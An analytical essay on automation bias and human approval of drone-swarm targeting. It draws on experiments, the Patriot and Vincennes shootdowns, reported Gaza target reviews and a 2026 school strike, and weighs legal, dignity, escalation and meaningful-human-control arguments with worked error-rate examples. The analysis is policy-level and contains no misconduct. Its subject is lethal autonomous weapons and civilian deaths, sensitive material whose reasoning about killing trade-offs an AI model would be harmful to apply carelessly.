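Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested it with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. It disagreed at random in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

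| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The first experiment's figures imply that when the robot disagreed, people reversed about 72% of their incorrect identifications but also about 53% of their correct ones, so they had some sense of when they had been wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference in the second experiment, where people gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of cases and to a machine that displayed its answer in a text box in 65.1%.

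The second experiment's figures are slightly inconsistent. If people reversed 67.3% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were correct, their accuracy should have fallen to about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people reversed incorrect answers more often, which would have kept accuracy above that level. The true drop may therefore be somewhat smaller than 24 percentage points.

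Changing an answer could be reasonable. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and they received no feedback during the task on whether either had been right. A person who is right 65% of the time should usually defer to a partner who is right 80% of the time when they disagree. But the participants overestimated the robot's ability, although it had told them it could be wrong. They also couldn't look at the evidence again. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model real targeting, and a military reviewer could normally study the image for longer or request another.

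A larger experiment gave people more to check. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

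People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The much higher figure from Holbrook's experiments isn't directly comparable, because about half of the recommendations here would have matched the person's first answer by chance, leaving little reason to switch. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rate was probably nearly double the overall 23%. Some switches were not errors, since the advice was often right.

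Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to follow the program. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, peaked at 25% for those in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may be worse than none, although the differences are small. Harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points, but they combined time limits with obscured aircraft features, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

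Future officers did better on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they were told it was still in training, while this information made little difference to civilians.

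Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that because the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They volunteered, took part three years later and knew more about AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, although Kahn and colleagues adjusted their estimates for practice scores and AI background. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a military reviewer can resist bad advice when the picture contains enough information to check it.

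Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem for a commander. But that figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the person was already right, the AI agreed, and the person had no reason to change their answer.

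Soldiers can be sceptical of machines in other settings. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding in their written explanations, and none mentioned following it blindly. Such explanations are weaker evidence than a count of errors, because people may defer to a machine without noticing. Soldiers may also trust a program to recognise an aircraft but not to decide what is right.

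None of these experiments reproduces the work of approving targets for a large swarm. Participants made 10 or 12 decisions, while a swarm's operator might review hundreds of nominations, most of them correct. That could make errors harder to catch, because an operator who has approved many correct nominations has reason to stop looking closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

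### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

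The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found several causes. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". Their operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

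That design made sense against a heavy missile attack, when operators would have had little time to think. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every missile. Like the few launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the real targets were far outnumbered. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to appear somewhere. If the system misclassified one friendly aircraft in a million observations, three million observations would produce three errors on average.

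The operators were also poorly prepared for this mixture. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had declined. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who later led the Army's work on Patriot operators' vigilance, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

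The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Army researchers wanted that too, but also told the Army to re-examine how much expertise crews needed. The second recommendation is as important as the first, because an operator who has a poor picture of the sky and little practice with aircraft may use a veto badly.

The automation also did its main job well, as none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A rule that slowed every engagement might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through, so the amount of review has to depend on what is in the air.

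### The USS Vincennes

People can also misidentify a target when the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* summarises the findings of the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral Fogarty, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired.

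Investigators attributed the mistake to the strain of a gun battle with Iranian speedboats minutes earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. The crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never faced the psychological pressure of a real fight.

Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and treat the case as an example of people rejecting correct output from a machine. The newspaper summarised narrower findings, that Aegis gave correct information about the aircraft's movements and the crew misinterpreted it. Software that compared the aircraft's altitude over several seconds could have warned the crew that it was climbing. But an autonomous system might still have fired, depending on its rules for attacking an unidentified aircraft.

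Human approval of a drone swarm's strikes can add targeting errors as well as remove them. An operator under attack may see a threat in an ambiguous image and order a strike that the software had not recommended.

### The Gaza target reviews

Press reports describe extremely hurried approval of targets in Gaza. Fortune (2024) summarised an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call into Lavender, software that reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled a militant. Unnamed intelligence officers said the list of potential targets at one point reached 37,000 people. They said reviewers spent only seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Conversation quotes one source who said he would "invest 20 seconds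 for each target" and acted as a rubber stamp.

The Israeli military disputes this, saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They believe commanders had instead decided how much confidence in an identification to accept.

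Both sides could be partly right, because analysts can rush an independent examination even when a rule requires one. The reports are too uncertain to measure human performance, but the time needed to review a long list shows why it creates pressure. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, the same work would take more than 770 shifts. If "90% accurate" meant that one name in ten was wrong, the list would have included 3,700 people who were not militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews, if they happened as described, were probably due to automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce targets.

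### An outdated file in Minab

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an error that is not visible in the file. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and suggested that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

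AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school in Minab is disputed. Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that US forces used Maven to identify priority targets during the campaign. Former officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that people were responsible (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

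These explanations are compatible, since someone may have approved a target that the software recommended from a record nobody had updated. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit that, with Maven and 20 people, matched the targeting performance of a 2003 operation with more than 2,000 support staff. Such a large reduction in staff is much of Maven's appeal, but some of the people removed might have noticed that a building had become a school.

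After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second program could help if it compared the target file with recent images or a current map, but it would probably repeat the mistake if it used the same outdated record.

### A thousand nominations

The effect of human approval can depend heavily on how carefully the reviewer checks each target. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer might catch 80% of the wrong targets (40) and mistakenly reject 4% of the 950 valid ones (38). A hurried reviewer might catch 20% of the wrong targets (10) and mistakenly reject 2% of the valid ones (19). These rates are invented because no armed force has published real ones.

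| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets refused | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Careful | 10 | 38 | 1.1% |
| Hurried | 40 | 19 | 4.1% |
| Refuses one in five at random | 40 | 190 | 5.0% |

The careful reviewer prevents 30 more wrong attacks than the hurried one but also refuses 19 more valid targets. Almost half of the careful reviewer's 78 refusals are mistakes, so a commander who looked only at refusals might think the reviewer was too cautious. The reviewer who refuses at random approves as many wrong targets as the hurried one and refuses ten times as many valid ones. Catching 20% of errors is therefore not evidence of skill unless the reviewer also approves most of the valid targets.

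The number of mistakes that get past a reviewer also depends on the software's error rate. If enemy decoys raised the number of wrong nominations from 50 to 200, a reviewer who still caught 80% would let 40 through, as many as the hurried reviewer did before.

The careful reviewer in the example catches fewer errors if they see only the image that the software used. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are visible in that image, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher. The other 20 can't be detected however long the reviewer looks, because the target is a convincing decoy or the image is a week old. The reviewer catches 24 of the 30 visible errors and none of the other 20, so 26 wrong targets get through instead of 10.

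A second reviewer with the same skill and the same picture would catch about five more errors and leave 21. If the first reviewer instead works alone but gets a new view from another drone, that view might expose half of the 20 hidden errors. Catching 80% of those ten would leave 18 wrong targets. In this example, better information helps catch more errors than a second reviewer does.

### What makes approval effective

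A reviewer needs time to examine the evidence and, if it is unclear, to wait for more, but with a large swarm the approval queue limits that time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. This is sensible, but their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Deliberating first is probably more useful when the reviewer can check the evidence again afterwards.

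A person approving a drone swarm's targets can catch the software's mistakes by checking them against a source that is unlikely to share them. This could be a view from another angle, a current map of schools and hospitals, or a report from troops nearby. A second drone with an identical camera may help with a vehicle half hidden by a wall, but not with a decoy that looks real from every side.

Training has to include situations in which the software fails. The Patriot crews had practised for missile attacks but then had to protect thousands of friendly aircraft. Swarm operators would need practice with bad weather, decoys and crowded streets, under enough pressure to resemble combat. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI may not be enough.

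Finally, reviewers must be free to refuse. If commanders demand a certain number of targets a day, or reviewers have to justify refusals but not approvals, even a well-trained person with good information may let doubtful cases through. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff could also be under standing orders to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. The experiments described here did not vary the penalty for refusing, so the size of its effect is unknown.

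An armed force could measure how well human approval catches machine errors by planting known errors in realistic exercises. The refusal rate alone is ambiguous, because a reviewer who approves 99% of nominated targets may have excellent software or may not be checking them. Planted errors would distinguish the two, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the reviewer catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%.

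## The arguments for and against requiring human authorisation

An exercise with planted errors could show how often a human reviewer catches a machine's mistakes, but it would not settle whether the law should require a reviewer. Some supporters think only a person may decide to kill, so they would keep the requirement even if reviewers caught very few mistakes. Some opponents would drop it even if reviewers caught many, because waiting for approval could lose a battle.

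The requirement could be strict, with a human approving every target, or looser, with a human approving a bounded mission. Most of the writers below discuss autonomous weapons in general, and their arguments don't all support the same version.

### Legal judgement

The law of armed conflict sets three main tests for an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if circumstances change.

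The answers depend on context that a camera may not capture. Striking a launcher beside a school would probably endanger more children at noon on a weekday than at night. The military value of the strike also depends on timing, as it may save a town the day before an enemy offensive but achieve almost nothing an hour before a ceasefire.

Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, argues from these rules in a way that does not depend on how good the software is. The rules address the people who plan or decide on an attack. A machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process whose results a commander has judged in advance, not applying the law. The group argues that because people must make that judgement for each attack, a machine may not move from one attack to the next until a person has made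 a new judgement.

The best reply concerns what counts as an "attack". Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, and does not claim that existing law confines autonomous weapons very narrowly. A commander who studies a forest, confirms that nobody lives there and releases a swarm for 15 minutes has arguably made the judgement the law requires. But Article 36 worries that armies will define an attack too broadly. If a week of strikes across a province counted as one attack, its expected overall result could look acceptable even though many of the individual strikes were unlawful. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much may change between a person's judgement and the strike.

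Verbruggen argues that a swarm's operator may find it harder to take precautions than the crew of an aircraft or an ordinary drone, who check whether the situation has changed before the final engagement. The drones in a swarm have simple sensors, and their data can arrive late. Verbruggen also warns that drones shot down during an attack could leave unexploded warheads among civilians. Human approval of targets would do little to reduce that danger, and limits on where armed swarms may fly would do more.

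### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because the enemy and their relatives deserve at least that much respect.

Sparrow argues that none of the three candidates for blame can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict everything a machine will do once it learns from experience. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does, but the aircraft chose its own target, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the aircraft chooses more freely. The machine cannot take the blame because it cannot suffer, so punishing it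 would be meaningless. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to be responsible for what they do.

Champagne and Tonkens answer in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Sparrow's argument implies that this would be unfair to the person who signs. It seems less unfair if that person is free to refuse and knows how often the weapon fails. If a swarm mislabels one civilian vehicle in 100 and is released in a district with 1,000 of them, the general who releases it can expect about ten to be wrongly nominated as targets, and can fairly be held responsible for accepting those errors.

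Sparrow's example also involves a machine with reasons of its own, whereas a program that labels a tanker lorry as a launcher has none. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A more practical difficulty with present swarms is that many people contribute to a mistake. The developer can blame the analyst who supplied old intelligence, and the analyst can blame the operator who approved the strike.

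Human approval does not by itself solve this. Sparrow points out that the problem returns when a person makes the final decision but relies on a computer's interpretation, as when a pilot's display marks an aircraft as hostile. Verbruggen asks whether it is just to hold operators accountable for a weapon they are struggling to control. An operator with ten seconds per target and a week-old image would be a convenient person to blame. The accountability argument therefore supports naming a responsible person who has enough time and information to decide, and the power to refuse. That person could be the operator or the commander who sets the limits of the mission.

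### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, and the philosopher Peter Asaro object to killing by algorithm even when the target is lawful. In their view, a decision to kill someone must involve a person who can understand what a life is worth and might choose to spare it. Software that matches people to a profile, they argue, treats them as objects. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, likewise holds that decisions to use force need "great care and respect for the value of human life".

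Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, also objects that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. A 2016 reply with the same main title argues that these weapons are not really morally different from those that armies already accept. An artillery shell cannot respect the people it hits either, and the gunner who fired it may never learn who they were.

A defender of the dignity argument could answer that somebody at least chose where the shell would land. But a commander who approves attacks in a small area for ten minutes has made a similar choice. The argument is stronger against software that picks out individuals by their appearance or behaviour, because a shell does not select people that way.

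The argument from dignity gives no reason to require human authorisation for attacks on uncrewed drones, and a two-second approval seems to show little more respect for the people targeted than no approval at all. If software killed fewer civilians than human operators did, anyone who put dignity first would also have to accept some extra deaths to keep the decision with humans. Some people would accept them, and experiments could not refute that moral judgement.

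### Escalation

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, warns of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to one another as trading programs did in May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. No outside authority could halt the fighting the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

Suppose two swarms face each other across a border, each programmed to answer every shot with two. If each reply takes three seconds, one accidental shot leads to a sixth reply of 64 shots 18 seconds later, probably before national leaders have heard about the accidental one.

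Misperception could start such an exchange. Verbruggen notes that if operators struggle to understand the state of their own swarm, an adversary will struggle even more. An unarmed surveillance swarm that strayed across the border might look like an attack.

There is no public record of two autonomous forces escalating a conflict in this way, so the argument depends heavily on the comparison with financial markets. Requiring approval for each target may also be a poor remedy. Operators under fire might approve return shots almost as fast as the software requested them, and the crew of the Vincennes made their disastrous decision within minutes. Limiting the total response would work better. If each swarm could fire only ten shots before a senior officer had to authorise more, the exchange would stop after 20 shots at most. The escalation argument supports human control over starting and widening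 a fight more than over each shot in it.

### Killing on a large scale

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, argued in a piece for West Point's Modern War Institute that armed, fully autonomous swarms are themselves weapons of mass destruction. One reason is that swarms are easy to enlarge. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and that many drones carrying bombs could cause mass casualties. The other is that the drones cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake and recognise that a wounded soldier is a lawful target only if still fighting.

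Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) reports similar fears of "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Choussat (2026) adds that indiscriminate killing is technically easier than fighting an army. A drone attacking an armoured vehicle has to find its weak point, while one attacking an unarmed person only has to reach them.

Intel's displays are weak evidence for this argument because they were light shows in undefended airspace. Kallenborn's closest real example is a 2018 attack by ten crude drones on a Russian base in Syria, and the two sides gave contradictory accounts of it. In a longer study, Kallenborn concludes that swarms could be effective at causing mass casualties but would probably be a poor strategic deterrent. The claim that swarms are "inherently" indiscriminate also seems too strong, since Kallenborn accepts that warships on the open sea are easier to recognise than soldiers on land,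 and recognition software can improve.

Human approval of each target would slow a massacre, but an attacker who wanted to kill civilians could remove the approval step. Kallenborn acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to verify a feature that exists mainly in code. The risk of massacre is a better argument for restricting who can obtain large armed swarms than for requiring human approval in armies that already try to obey the law.

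### Jamming

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but *Killer Robots* states the military case against human approval well. The link between a weapon and its supervisor is an obvious weak point. The enemy will attack it early and could disable every weapon that depends on it. The enemy can therefore defend cheaply against a swarm that needs approval to attack by jamming its radio.

But a broken link that blocks approval also prevents the operator from calling off an attack, for example if an ambulance stops beside the target. Article 36 argues that a weapon operating for a long time may need some way for people to intervene. Jamming removes that safeguard just when the drone has to act alone.

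Designers can program drones that lose contact to return, to continue searching without attacking, or to attack only a target that a person has already approved. The last option is reasonable for a bridge but riskier for a vehicle, because it may have driven away and another may have taken its place. The jamming argument is therefore stronger for some targets than for others, and it would weaken if armies developed more reliable links.

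### Seconds to respond

A drone flying at 50 metres per second that comes into view six kilometres away will arrive in two minutes. If 80 arrive together and a person takes ten seconds to approve each interception, that person can approve only 12 before the first drones hit. Sparrow expected the time available in air combat to become shorter than a person needs to decide. Armed forces have already automated some close defence, for example with the Phalanx gun on American warships.

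Supporters of human authorisation can accept this arithmetic but argue that it applies only to defence against incoming drones. Those drones have nobody aboard, so a mistaken interception may waste a missile or drop debris on someone, but it does not usually kill a crew. An operator searching for launchers, however, often has minutes to decide, and mistaking a lorry for a launcher can kill the family inside.

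A defensive weapon can still be dangerous. The Patriot batteries in Iraq were defending troops when they shot down two friendly aircraft. An army could also call an attack on a launcher defensive because the launcher might fire later. A rule that allowed faster decisions in defence would therefore have to specify what the drones may attack and how close the danger must be.

### Rivals who do not wait

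Sparrow also argues that once one country can field weapons without human oversight, all countries will have a powerful incentive to follow, because weapons that must wait for a person would be at a substantial disadvantage against those that don't.

The same incentive also gives rivals a reason to agree on limits. If both sides remove human approval, neither gains a lead and both run a greater risk of accidents. But they would struggle to trust such an agreement, because neither can easily check the other's code. It is also uncertain how much of an advantage removing approval gives. Waiting ten seconds could be fatal in a duel between aircraft but would hardly matter in an attack on parked ones. No public trial has pitted a swarm that waits for approval against one that does not.

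### Steadier than soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that software might obey the laws of war more consistently than people do. It does not panic or seek revenge, and it has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot first. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to the story they expect, and cites the Vincennes as an example.

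Arkin's argument is a strong one against relying on frightened soldiers, but a swarm's operator may be safe in another building and can let a drone be destroyed rather than fire at a doubtful target. Part of the benefit Arkin describes therefore comes from removing people from danger, which armies can do while still having a person decide whether to fire. It is fairer to compare the software with a rested reviewer who sees the same image, but too few error rates are public to show which performs better.

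Software that behaves consistently may also repeat its mistakes. Verbruggen describes a proposal to certify only systems that have proved better than people at complex, safety-critical tasks, which would test whether each weapon fulfils Arkin's hope. Even a weapon that passed could be safer with a person involved. An army could require approval from both the software and the operator before an attack, so that either could prevent the other's mistake.

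### Approval as a formality

Both sides of the debate distrust automatic approval by human operators. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an American argument that an operator who reflexively approves a machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". Article 36 makes much the same assumption, and the experiments on automation bias make the concern credible.

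Opponents of requiring human authorisation conclude that it could do harm by giving a false impression of control. A government could answer every complaint about a strike by saying that a person had approved it. Supporters conclude that approval must be improved by giving operators fewer requests and more time to judge each one. Whether this is possible depends on the mission. An operator who receives five requests a minute will struggle to judge them, but one who receives 20 in two hours can study each for several minutes.

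### If the software almost never misidentified a target

If software misidentified only one vehicle in a million, in combat as well as in tests, Arkin's argument would be much stronger. Kallenborn could no longer call swarms indiscriminate, although they could still kill on a large scale.

Software that recognised targets perfectly would weaken the legal argument for requiring human authorisation, but would not remove it. The software might also estimate how many people living near a launcher would be likely to die in a strike, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths would be acceptable to destroy it.

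The dignity argument would be unaffected. Sparrow's argument could even become stronger, because more capable machines might act more independently of the people who deploy them. Escalation would remain a danger, because two swarms could follow their instructions perfectly and still start a war that neither government wanted.

Better target recognition would not restore a jammed radio link or give a defender more time. It could also make human approval more of a formality, because people tend to check software less carefully when it is consistently accurate. Excellent test results would be a good answer to people who oppose autonomous weapons because of their mistakes, but not to Heyns or Sparrow, whose objections do not depend on accuracy.

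### Meaningful human control

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" as a starting point for discussion. As Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, recount, the group's papers put it at the centre of the international debate. The group lists four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users
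- accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place where it will operate
- a person's timely judgement, with a chance to intervene in time
- accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that supplies the weapon and the information

The list does not specify how much of each is enough. Ekelhof wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

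*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more exact account based on philosophical work on free will. It sets two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Under the tracking condition, the weapon's behaviour must change if the facts or people's moral reasons change. One program seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A launcher detector could fail in the same way if every launcher in its training images stood on a dirt road. Tracking also requires the drones to break off if children arrive and the commander would no longer want the attack.

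The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. People hold a drunk driver responsible for choosing to drink, even if the driver could not avoid the accident at the time. Similarly, a commander who releases a swarm without learning how it fails could be responsible for a later mistake that nobody could stop.

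By these standards, meaningful human control requires more than approving each target, and doesn't always require that approval. An operator who approves targets without understanding the software may not have meaningful control. A commander who understands it well and sets tight limits might, even without approving each target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose. They also leave open how reliable the tracking must be, so two governments could apply their theory to the same swarm and reach opposite conclusions.

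### Control over a swarm

Ekelhof also argued in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article for the ICRC's blog, that the debate focuses too narrowly on what people do while operating the weapon. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli apply this point to swarms. Many people shape an attack before a drone takes off. An analyst who puts one target forward and ignores another has already limited what the commander can choose. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use "command" to mean deciding what the force should do, and "control" to mean how it carries out the order. People have to control a large swarm as a whole, a change that Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) connects with mission-level command.

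Several later accounts agree that control should be spread over many stages. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes layered control that includes the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the review afterwards. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* imagines a strike that kills six civilians, and argues that an inquiry should examine not only the operator but also the designers and the planner who allowed the weapon into the area. In a similar view published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, human control means the processes and rules for using a weapon and does not require physical control of it.

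Dividing control among many people fits the way armies work, but it can make the standard of human control too easy to meet. If a hundred people each have a little control, a government may be able to claim that the weapon is under human control even though none of them considered the people it killed. The tracing condition offers some protection against this, because it requires at least one person to understand the weapon and its likely effects.

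Verbruggen is more doubtful about control over swarms, because operators will probably choose from ready-made tactics that reflect the designers' intentions more than the operators'. Verbruggen contrasts the Aegis system, for which commanders write specific rules before each mission, with the Patriot, whose operators choose among pre-programmed modes. Some experts think that Aegis therefore follows the commander's intentions more closely. But this flexibility did not prevent a terrible mistake by the Vincennes, which was an Aegis ship.

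Verbruggen also argues that people need some control during the mission because a swarm, unlike a missile, can do many different things after launch and its drones respond to one another. Such control may be difficult in a decentralised swarm, and some researchers doubt that an operator could always stop one that behaved dangerously. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts consider the group behaviour of such swarms inherently unpredictable, while others think designers can predict at least its simpler forms.

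Two works propose command instead of control as the goal. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that demands for direct oversight conflict with the benefits of autonomy. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", which people would draw up before deployment. These directives could still guide a drone that had lost its communications link, but they could not cover unforeseen situations, when human judgement would be most useful.

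### Approving a mission instead of each target

Authorising a bounded mission is a compromise between approving every target and letting the software choose targets without limits. A person sets the area, the time and the kinds of target, and the swarm may attack anything within those limits. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that armed forces already set such limits, for example when a fighter aircraft searches an assigned area for targets that other aircraft will attack. But the fighter's crew still judge what they find, so this practice is a precedent only for setting the limits.

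The protection depends on how tight the limits are. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer mission means less control. As a rough example, if three civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, 120 will enter an area of 20 square kilometres during a two-hour mission, but only one will enter an area of two square kilometres during a ten-minute mission. Software that mislabels 1% of them as targets would nominate an average of 1.2 civilian vehicles on the first mission and 0.01 on the second.

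A radar that transmits a known military signal is fairly easy to define as a target, while "a hostile person" is not. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out a swarm programmed to attack "hostile persons", however small the area it searched.

### One swarm, two missions

Suppose an army has 100 drones and first uses them to protect an airbase from the 80 attackers described above. One person cannot approve 80 interceptions in two minutes, but can authorise the whole defence at once. That authorisation might last five minutes and cover only small uncrewed aircraft in closed airspace. Most of the arguments for approving each target have little force here, because the attackers are uncrewed and a person has made a specific decision about a short engagement. The remaining dispute is about safeguards, such as whether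 someone must be able to stop the drones if a rescue helicopter enters the airspace.

The army then sends the same drones to attack missile launchers. The search area covers 20 square kilometres and contains 12 launchers and 1,000 civilian vehicles. As in the earlier examples, the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. It would nominate about 21 vehicles, almost half of them civilian. If the drones combined repeated sightings of the same vehicle, an operator could spend a minute on each nomination and finish in 21 minutes. Approving each target is therefore practical for this attack, although it was impossible for the defence.

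The army could instead restrict the mission to a two-square-kilometre forest with six launchers and only 20 other vehicles. The table compares the expected results, assuming that every attack hits and that, as before, a careful reviewer rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 4% of correct ones.

| Area | What a person approves | Launchers hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | The mission | 10.8 | 10 |
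| Whole area | Each target | 10.4 | 2 |
| Forest | The mission | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Forest | Each target | 5.2 | 0.04 |

Approving only the mission is a bad choice when the swarm covers the whole area, because it hits eight more civilian vehicles for almost no military gain. In the forest, the limits provide most of the protection. A swarm that needs no further approval there hits fewer civilian vehicles per launcher than a carefully reviewed swarm does in the whole area. But this result depends on knowing what is in the forest, and if the intelligence is old, both the operator and the commander may be wrong about that.

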